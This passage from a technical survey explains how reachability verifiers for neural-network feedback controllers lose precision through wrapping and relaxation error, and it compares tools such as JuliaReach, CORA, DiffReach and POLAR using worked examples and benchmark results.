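The verifier encloses the state set in a shape that the network analyser accepts, and gets back a set of control inputs with no record of which state led to which input. If it then restarts the plant analyser from this enclosure instead of the original state set, it also loses the original set's shape, which causes wrapping. A run of 50 control steps involves 100 conversions, one into and one out of the network at each step.

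Once a conversion discards the link between state and control, a better plant analyser cannot restore it. Without that link, the running example's sets grow by a factor of 2.57 per step, even if every other computation is exact.

The problem occurs in the tool NNV, which analyses the network with star sets (polytopes similar to constrained zonotopes) and the plant with zonotopes from the CORA toolbox. Schilling and colleagues report that on a unicycle model, NNV's sets widened quickly before it ran out of memory. In *POLAR*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) tried NNV on a rigid body with six state variables, where it completed 25 of 30 control steps, with extensive splitting, before running out of memory. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, it failed at the first step.

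Both papers criticise NNV for losing dependencies between the plant and the network, but neither separates this cause from others. Huang and colleagues also suspect that NNV did badly on their benchmarks because it was designed for linear systems. Goubault and Putot add in *RINO* that NNV's solvers have improved since some of the early comparisons.

### Through a ReLU layer

A network layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function to each coordinate. Zonotopes pass through the matrix and the constant exactly, so only the activation function introduces error.

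Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU unit lies between $l$ and $h$. If $l \ge 0$ the output is $z$, and if $h \le 0$ it is 0, so neither case needs a relaxation. If $l < 0 < h$, the verifier draws the chord from $(l, 0)$ to $(h, h)$. The ReLU never rises above this line, and Huang and colleagues prove that the gap between them is largest at $z = 0$. Moving the line down by half that gap gives

$$\max(0,z) \in \frac{h}{h-l}\,z + \mu + [-\mu, \mu], \qquad \mu = \frac{-lh}{2(h-l)}.$$

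The verifier scales the unit's existing generators by the slope $h/(h-l)$ and adds one new generator of length $\mu$. The new generator has length 0.25 for inputs in $[-1,1]$ and 0.045 for inputs in $[-0.1,1]$. The old generators keep their factors $\beta_i$, so the output zonotope still records how the control depends on the state.

Linear bound propagation uses the same chord as the upper line. Below the ReLU, any line $\lambda z$ with $0 \le \lambda \le 1$ is valid, and CROWN normally takes $\lambda = 0$ or $\lambda = 1$, whichever leaves the smaller gap. CROWN then works backwards from the output:

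```
write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units
for each hidden layer, from last to first:
    replace each unit by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight
    write the layer's inputs in terms of the previous layer's units
```

CROWN multiplies the signed weights of all the layers together before it computes any ranges, so contributions through different units can cancel in the resulting affine functions.

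### Why the slope matters more than the range

The running example's controller, $u = -0.5x_1 - x_2$, shows what these choices do to a loop. With $s = 0.5x_1 + x_2$, a network with two ReLU units can compute it as

$$u = \max(0,-s) - \max(0,s).$$

If $s$ ranges over $[-R,R]$, both units can switch. The zonotope relaxation replaces $\max(0,s)$ with $\tfrac12 s + \tfrac14R \pm \tfrac14R$ and treats the other unit the same way, which gives $u = -s \pm \tfrac12R$. The slope is exact, but the computed range of the control is $\pm1.5R$. The true range is $\pm R$, which is also what plain interval arithmetic gives.

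The table compares four ways to bound this control. The growth factors are long-run rates for a verifier that keeps all its generators and recomputes $R$ at every step.

| Bound on the control | Computed range | Growth per step |
|---|---|---|
| Range only | $\pm R$ | 2.57 |
| $-0.5s \pm 0.5R$ (lower lines with $\lambda = 0$) | $\pm R$ | 1.31 |
| $-1.5s \pm 0.5R$ (lower lines with $\lambda = 1$) | $\pm 2R$ | 1.00 |
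| $-s \pm 0.5R$ (lower lines parallel to the chord) | $\pm 1.5R$ | 0.98 |

Only the last enclosure shrinks, and its range is 50% wider than the one from interval arithmetic. A network analyser that looks precise on its own, where users usually judge it by its output range, may therefore be a poor choice inside a loop. Huang and colleagues make the same point about network verifiers in general, since most aim to bound the output rather than approximate the function from input to output.

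Even the best of the four decays by only 2 per cent per step, compared with 50 per cent for the true set. The gap is entirely relaxation error and would disappear if $s$ stayed on one side of zero. That rarely happens near a target state, because the control changes sign there.

### JuliaReach's conversion

Schilling and colleagues keep separate analysers and try to lose as little precision as possible when converting sets between them. Their tool, JuliaReach, uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network.

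In general, a Taylor model cannot represent a zonotope exactly, because the zonotope may have more generators than the Taylor model has variables. Schilling and colleagues therefore use what they call a structured zonotope, which is the sum of a parallelepiped and a box. In $n$ dimensions, its $2n$ generators are the columns of a matrix $[M\ D]$, where $M$ is any $n\times n$ matrix and $D$ is diagonal.

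To convert a Taylor model into this form, the verifier takes the constant terms as the centre and the linear coefficients as $M$. It encloses the nonlinear terms in intervals, moves the intervals' midpoints into the centre, and adds their half-widths to the remainder's to get $D$. The paper's example is

$$p_1 = 1.7 - 0.5a_1 + 0.4a_2 + 0.6a_1^2, \qquad p_2 = 1.2 + 0.3a_1 + 0.8a_2 + 0.6a_2^2,$$

with $a_1$ and $a_2$ in $[-1,1]$ and no remainder. Each quadratic term lies in $[0,0.6]$, which is $0.3 \pm 0.3$. The structured zonotope therefore has

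$$c = \begin{pmatrix}2.0\\1.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad [M\ D] = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5&0.4&0.3&0\\0.3&0.8&0&0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its area is 4.84, compared with 6.72 for its interval hull. The way back is exact, because the columns of $M$ become linear coefficients again and $D$ becomes the remainder:

$$2.0 - 0.5a_1 + 0.4a_2 + [-0.3,0.3], \qquad 1.5 + 0.3a_1 + 0.8a_2 + [-0.3,0.3].$$

Converting this Taylor model to a zonotope again gives the same zonotope, but the first conversion has already lost the original curve. At $a_1 = a_2 = 0$, the original model gave the single point $(1.7, 1.2)$, whereas the new one gives the box $[1.7,2.3]\times[1.2,1.8]$.

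JuliaReach avoids this loss for the state by never converting the state back. It uses the zonotope only as the network's input and continues the plant analysis from the Taylor model it already had:

```
T_x := Taylor model of the initial states
for each control step:
    Z_in  := structured zonotope containing T_x      # for the network only
    Z_out := zonotope containing N(x) for all x in Z_in
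    Z_out := Z_out reduced to the form [M D]         # Girard's rule
    T_u   := Taylor model of Z_out                   # exact
    T_x   := result of running the plant from T_x with control T_u
```

The surplus in `Z_in` can still widen the control set, but it no longer enters the state set directly. So the conversion does not wrap the state, though the Taylor model's remainder still can.

Schilling and colleagues define `T_u` over its own domain, with one variable per control input. Read literally, this definition keeps the relations among the state variables but treats the new control as independent of them. In the running example, that would again give a growth rate of 2.57.

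Reusing the state's variables in `T_u` would be unsound unless every generator kept a label identifying its variable. Suppose the running example starts from $x_1 = a_1$, $x_2 = a_2$. The control $-0.5a_1 - a_2$ then has the generators $-0.5$ and $-1$. If the reduction puts $-1$ into $M$ and $0.5$ into $D$, and the verifier treats $M$'s variable as $a_1$, it gets $u = -a_1 \pm 0.5$. At $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = -1$, this gives a range from $-1.5$ to $-0.5$, which excludes the real control, $0.5$. Labels like those in polynomial zonotopes would make the reuse safe.

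### How well the conversion works

The main test was the unicycle on which NNV had failed. It has four state variables and is controlled by a network with 500 hidden units, which issues a new control every 0.2 seconds. The task is to prove that every trajectory ends in a small target region after 10 seconds, or 50 control steps. Simulated trajectories reach the region only just before the 10 seconds are up, which leaves little room for overapproximation.

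Without splitting, JuliaReach proved the property for three of the four state variables and narrowly failed to prove it for the fourth, a position coordinate. With the initial set split into 24 pieces, it verified the property for all four variables in 93 seconds. Sherlock, which replaces the network with a polynomial, needed no splitting but took 526 seconds, mainly because it repeats its analysis for each of the network's two outputs.

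The ranking was reversed on the oscillating system TORA, here with a ReLU controller. The zonotope relaxation was so coarse that JuliaReach had to split the initial set heavily, and it took 2,040 seconds, compared with 30 for Sherlock. The relaxation error dominated, and a better conversion would not have helped much. On a double pendulum whose network has two outputs, Sherlock diverged after one control step. When Schilling and colleagues cut each dimension of the initial set into 30,000 parts and started Sherlock from the resulting pieces, it still diverged after seven steps. JuliaReach completed all 20 steps in 4 seconds without splitting.

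These times are out of date. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the current versions of four tools on the same hardware. The table shows results for three of the tools on three of the twelve benchmarks, and includes the number of pieces where the report mentions splitting.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s (21 pieces) |
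| TORA, ReLU controller | 9.0 s | 2.9 s (12 pieces) | 66 s (240 pieces) |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024 pieces) | not verified |

JuliaReach is now much faster, but it still has to split the initial set into many pieces for TORA. It could verify the quadrotor only after the initial set was shrunk to a hundredth of its width in each direction.

Only one tool, CORA, reported a proof for the benchmark with the most frequent control steps, a pole balanced on a cart, and only after shrinking the initial set to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension. The benchmark's network computes a new control every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps make the enclosures more conservative, as one would expect if every network evaluation adds some overapproximation.

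### One kind of set for the whole loop

A verifier needs no conversion between set types if it uses the same type for the plant and the network. CORA does this with polynomial zonotopes, and Goubault and Putot's tool RINO does it with ordinary zonotopes. RINO writes every quantity in the loop as an affine form, which is a centre plus multiples of shared factors that range from $-1$ to $1$. The network is then another nonlinear function inside the plant's equation, and the control's affine form keeps the state's factors.

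RINO handles only smooth activation functions, which it builds from the exponential function, for example $\tanh(z) = 2/(1+e^{-2z}) - 1$. On benchmarks with small networks, its final sets were about as tight as those of Verisig 2.0, which passes Taylor models through the network. RINO was 39 to 500 times faster in the paper's table.

It also computes inner approximations, which are sets that contain only reachable states. The outer set can exceed the true reachable set by at most the gap between the inner and outer sets. In an adaptive cruise control problem, the inner and outer bounds on the lead car's position agreed to every printed digit after 50 control steps. An inner approximation can also prove that a loop is unsafe.

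Removing the conversion does not remove wrapping. Goubault and Putot found that shorter time steps did not necessarily make RINO's sets tighter. For a two-variable system with a tanh controller, followed for 7 time units, reducing the time step from 0.05 to 0.01 widened the final interval from 0.12 to 0.24 for the first variable and from 0.05 to 0.22 for the second. The network ran 35 times in both cases, so the extra width came from the plant analysis. Goubault and Putot attribute this effect to enclosing intermediate sets more often. On most of their other benchmarks, the step size made little difference.

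### DiffReach

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines Taylor models for the plant with CROWN for the network. Its tool, DiffReach, runs on GPUs, which work best with fixed-size arrays. DiffReach therefore limits the polynomial to linear terms, plus optional products of a state variable with time, and encloses everything else in the remainder.

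The simplest way to pass a linear Taylor model through a network is forwards, layer by layer, but this puts the remainder in a new box at every layer. If two successive layers have the weight matrix $W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$ and we ignore the activation functions, a remainder of radius $(1,1)$ grows to $(4,4)$. The true radius is $(2,2)$, because $W^2$ is twice the identity. This is the wrapping effect, occurring across layers instead of time steps. CROWN avoids it by multiplying the weights together before computing a box.

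Standard CROWN produces an upper and a lower affine function with different slopes, but a linear Taylor model has only one slope. Shen and Chou therefore force the two functions to share a slope. One way to do this is to make the two lines at each unit parallel, as in the last row of the earlier table.

CROWN also expects a box as its input. DiffReach writes the state as $x = c + Az + r$, where $z$ ranges over a box and $r$ over the remainder $I$, and treats

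$$\tilde N(z, r) = N(c + Az + r)$$

as a new network with the inputs $z$ and $r$. The new network simply has one more linear layer at the front. CROWN then gives bounds of the form

$$Pz + Qr + b_{\text{low}} \;\le\; \tilde N(z,r) \;\le\; Pz + Qr + b_{\text{high}}.$$

The control's Taylor model has the linear part $Pz$, and its remainder must contain $Qr$ and everything between the two constants. Because the state and the control share the variables $z$, terms in $z$ from the plant and the controller can cancel.

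This cancellation does not extend to the remainder. At every control step, the method bounds $Qr$ with an interval, which discards the control's dependence on the state's remainder. If a remainder stayed separate in the running example, it would grow by a factor of 2.57 per step, as a boxed state does. DiffReach limits this growth by changing coordinates between time steps and keeping a short record of symbolic remainders, but it still works best while the linear part is much larger than the remainder.

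### What the DiffReach experiments show

Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with immrax on a quadrotor, starting from 128 random initial sets. The interval method in immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but it returned infinite volumes in up to 95 per cent of cases because of numerical overflow. Its sets were still very loose when the initial set was split into 64 pieces.

On a discrete-time system whose plant was itself a neural network, CROWN gave slightly tighter sets than DiffReach. CROWN treated all the time steps as one deep network, so it never had to enclose an intermediate state. DiffReach starts again at each step and was about 100 times faster.

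For longer runs, Shen and Chou divided the computed volume by the volume covered by a dense sample of trajectories. The table gives the median ratio for the quadrotor as the horizon lengthens.

| Horizon | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural plant model, discrete time | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Neural controller, continuous time | 1.86 | 2.16 | 3.83 | 3.87 | 18.6 |
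| The same, with 8 pieces | 1.92 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 3.04 | 6.24 |

The rise from 1.86 to 18.6 understates the problem, because the medians cover only runs whose volumes stayed finite. Shen and Chou report that 42 per cent of the continuous-time runs were unstable without splitting and 24 per cent with it. If the 42 per cent applies to the longest horizon, the median over all runs would be at about the 86th percentile of the finite ones. Leaving out the unstable runs also explains how a ratio can fall as the horizon grows, as it does in the last row.

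However, volume exaggerates errors in high dimensions. The continuous-time quadrotor has 12 state variables, and if the volume covers all of them, a ratio of 18.6 means sides about 28 per cent too long on average. The discrete-time model has only three variables, so its ratio of 1.89 means sides about 24 per cent too long. The finite runs in the two settings therefore differ much less in side length than in volume, and the large share of unstable runs is the more worrying result. Shen and Chou do not say whether the cause was wrapping, relaxation error or the lost dependence on the remainder.

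DiffReach also scales well. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, it computed 100 steps in 0.2 seconds, and its position intervals were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from sampling. Its bounds were looser for a ten-joint arm, where the computed range of the tip was 0.84 by 1.23, compared with 0.48 by 0.63 for the samples. Splitting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced the computed range only to 0.74 by 0.90.

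Because the whole computation is differentiable, Shen and Chou could add the width of the reachable sets to a network's training loss. Networks trained this way had much tighter enclosures and performed only slightly worse at their tasks. This may be the most practical response to relaxation error, since it changes the network instead of the verifier. A planner built on DiffReach ran about 10 times per second on a real robot arm, although its guarantees apply to the learned model of the arm's task, not to the robot.

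### Do other tools use only intervals?

Shen and Chou write that earlier tools of this kind, citing POLAR and CROWN-Reach, typically connect the plant and network analysers "through interval-only interfaces", which discard the affine dependencies. This contradicts the description of POLAR by Huang and colleagues, who developed it. POLAR's network analysis takes a Taylor model in the initial state's variables as input and returns another in the same variables. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting enclosures are valid for each initial state separately, which a method that passed on only intervals could not achieve. POLAR also does not use CROWN.

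There is less evidence for CROWN-Reach. Its developers, Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang, contributed to the report by Sasaki and colleagues, which describes the plant's Taylor models as "symbolically combined" with CROWN's linear bounds. This also contradicts the claim, but the full description of the algorithm was still in preparation in 2026.

A weaker version of the claim may be true of CROWN-Reach. A verifier can run CROWN on the interval hull of the state set, which gives affine bounds in $x$, and then substitute the state's Taylor model for $x$. The control remains linked to the state, and the box is only the region on which the bounds must hold. However, a larger region means more relaxation error. After one step of the running example, $s = 0.5x_1 + x_2$ has a radius of 0.375 over the true set and 1.125 over its hull. For the network with two ReLU units, the control error would be 0.56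 instead of 0.19. Feeding the Taylor model to CROWN directly, as DiffReach does, avoids this increase.

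## Replacing the controller with a polynomial and carrying its error forward

CROWN keeps the control linked to the state by bounding the network with affine functions. Several tools use a polynomial instead. For the current state set they compute a polynomial $p_k$ and an error bound $e_k$ such that

$$N(x) \in p_k(x) + [-e_k, e_k] \quad \text{for all } x \in \hat{\mathcal{X}}_k.$$

The polynomial and its error bound form a Taylor model of the network. The verifier substitutes the state's Taylor model for $x$ to express the control in terms of the initial state, so terms from the plant and the controller can cancel.

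Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, compared this approach with passing on only the network's output range. They tested both on TORA, the oscillating system, with a controller of 300 units and an initial set 0.01 wide in each dimension. The enclosure became unusable after two control steps with output ranges, whereas the tool completed 20 steps with polynomials, even from an initial set ten times as wide.

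They blame the wrapping effect for the failure, but most of it looks like dependency loss. On the wider set, their first polynomial was

$$p = 0.62 + 1.01x_1 + 0.54x_2 - 0.69x_3 - 2.1x_4$$

plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001, and the error bound was 0.018. The fourth state obeys $\dot x_4 = u$, and a control step lasts one time unit. The coefficient of $x_4$ on its own starting value is therefore $1 - 2.1 = -1.1$. If the verifier knows only the control's range, the magnitudes add up to 3.1. The polynomial is almost affine, so nearly all of its benefit comes from the slopes.

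### Fitting the whole network at once

Sherlock, the tool that Dutta and colleagues extended, samples states from the current set, runs the network on them and fits a polynomial, usually of degree 2, to the outputs by regression. The fit doesn't bound the error between the samples, so Sherlock computes a bound separately. It first covers the set with boxes and approximates the polynomial on each box by an affine function, to within a tolerance. It then uses a mixed-integer program, which represents the ReLU network exactly, to compute the largest difference between these affine pieces and the network. The error bound $e_k$ is the sum of the tolerance and this difference.

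The optimisation can take most of the computing time. On TORA with the wider initial set, it took 80 per cent of the 37 seconds. Dutta and colleagues also expect trouble with large initial sets, which need polynomials of higher degree, and with trajectories that spread apart before they converge.

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, removed the restriction to ReLU networks by using Bernstein polynomials. For a function $f$ on $[0,1]$, the Bernstein polynomial of degree $d$ is

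$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} f\!\left(\tfrac{i}{d}\right)\binom{d}{i}x^i(1-x)^{d-i}.$$

Building the polynomial requires only the controller's values on a grid. With several state variables, ReachNN uses a grid over the smallest box around the state set. The polynomial must therefore approximate the controller over a region larger than the state set, although the box doesn't replace the state set.

The error bound relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the network's output can change. If the box's widest side is $w$, a general theorem bounds the error by

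$$\frac{L}{2}\sqrt{\tfrac1{d_1} + \dots + \tfrac1{d_m}}\; w.$$

This bound is very loose. With two variables and degree 3 in each, it is $0.41Lw$, while a constant equal to the controller's output at the centre of the box would have an error of at most $0.71Lw$. Halving the bound requires four times the degree. ReachNN therefore also divides the box into small cells, measures the error at each cell's centre and uses $L$ to bound the error in the rest of the cell. With $L = 5$, sides of 0.1 and a sampling precision of 0.001, this requires about 500,000 cells in two dimensions and $10^{12}$ in four.

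In 2019 timings on a two-variable benchmark with a ReLU controller, ReachNN took 3,184 seconds and Sherlock took 41. But ReachNN was more general, since it also handled networks that mix ReLU and tanh units.

### Verisig's differential equations

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, avoided fitting anything. The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ satisfies $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$, so a solver can compute a unit's output by integrating

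$$\dot g = z\,g\,(1-g), \qquad g(0) = 0.5,$$

from time 0 to time 1, where $g(1) = \sigma(z)$. The input $z$ stays constant during this artificial time. Verisig turns each hidden layer into one such phase and joins the phases to the plant's own equations. The result is a hybrid system, meaning one that switches between sets of differential equations, and it is exactly equivalent to the original loop. A similar equation works for tanh, but ReLU units don't fit.

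All the error therefore comes from the solver, Flow*, which computes Taylor models for the network's phases as it does for the plant. Wrapping now occurs in more dimensions, because a layer of 16 units needs 32 variables and the solver has to re-enclose their remainders at every small step of the artificial time.

Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on Mountain Car, a reinforcement-learning task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They split the starting positions into 13 intervals and verified 12 of them, in 8 to 24 minutes each. The remaining interval contained a real failure, a starting position from which the car scored 88 instead of the required 90. In the ReachNN comparison, Verisig verified one sigmoid benchmark in 27 seconds, compared with 1,467 seconds for ReachNN. On two other benchmarks, Verisig's enclosures blew up after 22 and 7 control steps, while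 ReachNN succeeded.

### POLAR, one neuron at a time

Fitting a polynomial to the whole network becomes impractical when the network has more than a few inputs. POLAR instead approximates each activation function, which has only one input, with a polynomial and combines the results layer by layer. In each layer, it multiplies the incoming Taylor model by the weights, finds each unit's input range, and substitutes the resulting Taylor model into that unit's polynomial.

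When a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive, POLAR approximates the ReLU with a Bernstein polynomial, lowered by half the largest gap between the two. The remaining error is at most half that gap in either direction. The zonotope relaxation does the same with the chord, which is the degree-1 Bernstein polynomial. For inputs in $[-1,1]$, the error bound is 0.25 at degree 1, 0.125 at degrees 2 and 3, and 0.094 at degree 4.

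The improvement matters in the running example, whose controller is $u = \max(0,-s) - \max(0,s)$ with $s$ in $[-R,R]$. Before lowering, the two quadratics are $(R-s)^2/4R$ and $(R+s)^2/4R$. Subtracting them cancels the squared terms and leaves exactly $-s$. The control is then $-s \pm 0.25R$, compared with $-s \pm 0.5R$ at degree 1. If the verifier gives every past error its own variable, the enclosure shrinks by 27 per cent per step at degree 2, compared with 2 per cent at degree 1.

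For smooth units, POLAR tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder after insertion. Huang and colleagues justify this with a sigmoid example in which the polynomial with the smaller approximation error leaves the larger remainder, about $\pm0.047$ against $\pm0.025$. The first figure is probably a mistake, because the incoming remainder of 0.1 times the slope of 0.25 gives 0.025, and the other terms add less than 0.001. That polynomial's remainder is still the larger of the two, but by much less than reported.

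### How the error grows from step to step

A polynomial approximates the controller well on one set at one time step. The error interval must then pass through the loop at every later step, where wrapping enlarges it.

Take a linear plant and ignore the polynomial's curvature. At step $k$, the verifier stores the state as $x = q_k(a) + r$, where $q_k$ is a polynomial in the initial deviations $a$ and $r$ lies in a box of radius $\rho_k$. If $p_k$ has slope $K_k$, the network contributes $K_k r + \delta$ to the control's remainder, with $|\delta| \le e_k$. The state's next remainder is

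$$r' = (A + BK_k)\,r + B\delta.$$

With one control input, $B\delta$ is a line segment. The following step turns and shears it, and adds a new segment in the direction $B$. If the verifier puts the result in a box each time, the radius follows

$$\rho_{k+1} = |A + BK_k|\,\rho_k + |B|\,e_k.$$

Ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic does worse. It computes the control first and encloses $K_k r$ in an interval, so the plant solver can no longer tell that this interval depends on the state's remainder. The recursion becomes

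$$\rho_{k+1} = \big(|A| + |B||K_k|\big)\,\rho_k + |B|\,e_k.$$

The matrices are the same as in the test for plain boxes, but they now act only on the remainder. In the running example, the long-run factors are 1.0 and 2.57 per step. If the loop starts from a known state and the network error is a constant $e$, the true radius of the accumulated position error after ten steps is $2.2e$. The first recursion gives $7.8e$ and the second about $7{,}500e$.

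A better polynomial only postpones this growth. With a growth factor of 2.57 per step, making every $e_k$ ten times smaller delays it by between two and three steps. Controllers that run more often have a smaller factor per step, but they take more steps. The error bound also depends on the remainder, because $p_k$ must be valid on the whole set, including the surplus. In a stable loop, the polynomial part $q_k$ shrinks while $\rho_k$ grows, and eventually the enclosure is little more than a box.

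Flow*'s symbolic remainders reduce the wrapping between calls to the network. Dutta and colleagues used a queue size of 200, which equals the number of integration steps in the whole TORA run. But the queue doesn't recover how the network's error depends on the state, because that error is still added as a plain interval.

### What POLAR stores inside the network

The same wrapping occurs from layer to layer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, a faster version of POLAR, state plainly that Taylor models are "not free from wrapping effects", because interval arithmetic computes their remainders. POLAR's remedy adapts Flow*'s method to the network:

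```
store the input remainder with the identity matrix
for each layer with weights W:
    find the units' input ranges       # boxes the stored errors temporarily
    choose a polynomial for each unit
    D := diagonal matrix of the polynomials' linear coefficients
    multiply every stored matrix by D W
    J := box around the activation errors and the nonlinear terms' remainders
    store J with the identity matrix
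return the polynomial + box around the sum of (stored matrix * stored box)
```

Each layer thus contributes one box and one matrix. The matrix combines the weights and slopes of all later layers, so positive and negative terms can cancel before the program computes an interval. The number of matrix products grows with the square of the number of layers, which is acceptable for the small networks typical of control.

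The remainder still loses its dependencies in two places, one of which is the nonlinear part of each polynomial. In the two-unit network above, a small remainder of radius $\rho$ in $s$ passes through the linear terms exactly, but squaring it together with the polynomial part adds about another $\rho$ to the control. The squares would cancel between the two units, as they do for the polynomial part, if the verifier didn't box them first.

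The other loss occurs at the output, where POLAR must combine all the stored errors into one interval per control input to return an ordinary Taylor model. These errors include the image of the state's own remainder, so the second recursion still applies from one control step to the next, even though POLAR avoids most of the wrapping between layers.

### What the experiments measured

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of symbolic remainders by running the analysis with and without them. They used a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a sigmoid controller with three hidden layers of 64 units. The table gives the width of one state variable's remainder after 50 control steps. The polynomial degree was 3 in the first two rows and 4 in the others.

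| Initial radius | Taylor only | With Bernstein | With symbolic remainders | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 | 0.000065 | 0.000065 |
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0017 | 0.00022 | 0.00022 |
| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | 0.00092 | 0.00081 |
| 0.4 | failed | failed | failed | 0.037 |

Symbolic remainders made the final remainder five to eight times narrower. The rest of the method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that wrapping between layers was a major source of error. Symbolic remainders also saved time, because smaller sets are easier to process. In the third row, the run took 403 seconds with them and 761 without.

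Bernstein polynomials made little difference until the initial set was large. With a radius of 0.4, POLAR used them for only about 3 per cent of the activation functions, but the run failed without them. The last doubling of the radius made the remainder 46 times wider. Wrapping is not necessarily the reason, because doubling the radius makes the truncation error of a degree-4 polynomial about 32 times larger.

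On the same quadrotor, with the largest initial set, POLAR finished 50 steps in 1,271 seconds. Verisig 2.0, which passes Taylor models through the network's layers instead of using Verisig's differential equations, took more than five hours for three steps. By the fourth step, the remainders of its control inputs had reached $10^{15}$. On adaptive cruise control, POLAR took 312 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 5,045.

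POLAR-Express processes the units of a layer in parallel and uses the tight ReLU error described above, whereas the original POLAR relied on samples and a Lipschitz constant for the error. On one ReLU benchmark, these changes cut the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds and tightened the reachable sets. Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that POLAR-Express was faster and tighter than six other tools. Neither the parallel processing nor the tighter ReLU error affects the collapse at the output.

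### Polynomial zonotopes around the whole loop

CORA represents the plant's states with polynomial zonotopes. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, extended their use to the network. For each unit, CORA bounds the input, chooses a quadratic approximation and applies it to the set. It then adds the approximation error as a new independent generator. For a ReLU with inputs in $[-1,1]$, the quadratic is the same as POLAR's degree-2 polynomial.

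For smooth units, CORA bounds the approximation error by sampling and adds a safety margin, set to 0.001 in the experiments. Each smooth unit therefore adds at least this much error, however small the state set becomes, so the enclosure of a contracting loop cannot shrink to a point.

CORA differs from POLAR mainly in how it joins the control to the state. It lines up the generators that both sets inherited from the state, including the independent generators that hold old errors, rather than combining every state with every control. Take the plant $x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)$ with the controller $u = -0.5x$, and let the current state be $x = \alpha + 0.1\beta$, where $\beta$ is an old error. CORA stores the control as $-0.5\alpha - 0.05\beta$ and gets $0.5\alpha + 0.05\beta$ for the next state. A Taylor model with interval remainders gets $0.5\alpha \pm 0.15$, so its remainder grows from 0.1 to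 0.15 while the true error halves to 0.05.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless class CORA among the tools that compute only ranges, because its factors need not be the variables of the initial state. This distinction matters for tracing a later state back to its starting point. Wrapping depends more on whether the control stays linked to the current state and its errors, and CORA preserves more of that link than POLAR does.

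It does so only until it reduces the set. A quadratic layer turns 20 dependent generators into 230, and a second layer turns those into 26,795, of which at most 10,625 remain after merging identical terms. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore recommend order reduction after each layer of a deep network. This reduction brings wrapping back. It also gives the selected terms new factors that no longer match the state's, so that part of the control enters the plant as if it were independent of the state.

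A linear approximation does not create the extra terms, but it has a larger relaxation error. For a collision-avoidance network analysed on its own, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic approximations in the first two layers and linear ones in the rest. They left automating this choice for future work.

In their 2022 comparison, CORA verified adaptive cruise control and a three-variable tanh benchmark in 2 seconds each, while POLAR took 312 and 31 seconds. CORA failed on a two-variable tanh benchmark that POLAR verified in 3 seconds. They attribute CORA's speed advantage to their zonotope remainder, which avoids the rapid growth of interval remainders, as the recursions suggest. But they copied the other tools' times from earlier papers, and such times can vary widely. For Verisig 2.0 on adaptive cruise control, they list 1,512 seconds, while Huang and colleagues measured 5,045 seconds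 on a single core.

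## Finding the cause when an enclosure grows too fast

When a verifier returns "unknown" because its last sets are enormous, any of the four causes or the ODE solver's own error may be responsible. Six tests help to tell these apart, and they work best on a log of the widths of the state set, the control set and the remainders at every step. The most informative steps are the early ones, where the enclosure first becomes noticeably wider than the spread of simulated trajectories, because all the widths are large later on.

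We can practise on a failed run of the running example, whose controller is the two-unit ReLU network $u = \max(0,-s) - \max(0,s)$ with $s = 0.5x_1 + x_2$. The verifier bounds $u$ by $-s \pm 0.5R$, where $R$ is the largest $|s|$ on the current set, and encloses each new state set in a box. The box starts as a square of radius $(1,1)$ and reaches radius $(7.4, 5.7)$ after five steps and $(49, 38)$ after ten. It grows by 46 per cent per step.

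### Sample trajectories

The first test is to simulate the loop from the corners of the initial set and from random points inside it. If the samples spread about as fast as the enclosure, the growth is true expansion, and no setting in the verifier will remove it. If a sample violates the specification, the loop is probably unsafe and a tighter enclosure won't help. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA starts with random simulations in the ARCH-COMP competition. If a run violates the specification, CORA then encloses that run rigorously, because a simulation alone doesn't prove the violation.

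In the running example, the samples have a radius of $(0.0027, 0.0015)$ after ten steps. The loop contracts by about half per step, so all the growth in the enclosure is overapproximation.

Samples can only underestimate the true set, sometimes badly. Over the box $[-1,1]^{12}$, the sum of the coordinates reaches 12, but the largest sum among 1,000 random points is typically a little over 6. Sampling the corners gives the exact hull for a linear loop, but not for a nonlinear one. Sampling disturbances at random also underestimates the set, because they largely cancel over time, whereas the worst case may push the same way at every step. One step is too few to judge by, because the position radius in the running example rises from 1 to 1.25 before it starts to shrink.

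### Compare the growth rates of the local loop

The second test is to differentiate the plant and the network along one simulated trajectory, which gives a closed-loop matrix $M_k = A + BK_k$ for each step, where $K_k$ is the network's Jacobian. Multiplying the initial radius by $|M_k\cdots M_1|$ estimates the true growth, and multiplying it by $|M_k|\cdots|M_1|$ estimates the growth when the verifier computes a new box at every step. Replacing each $|M_k|$ in the second product with $|A|+|B||K_k|$ estimates the growth when the verifier also ignores how the control depends on the state.

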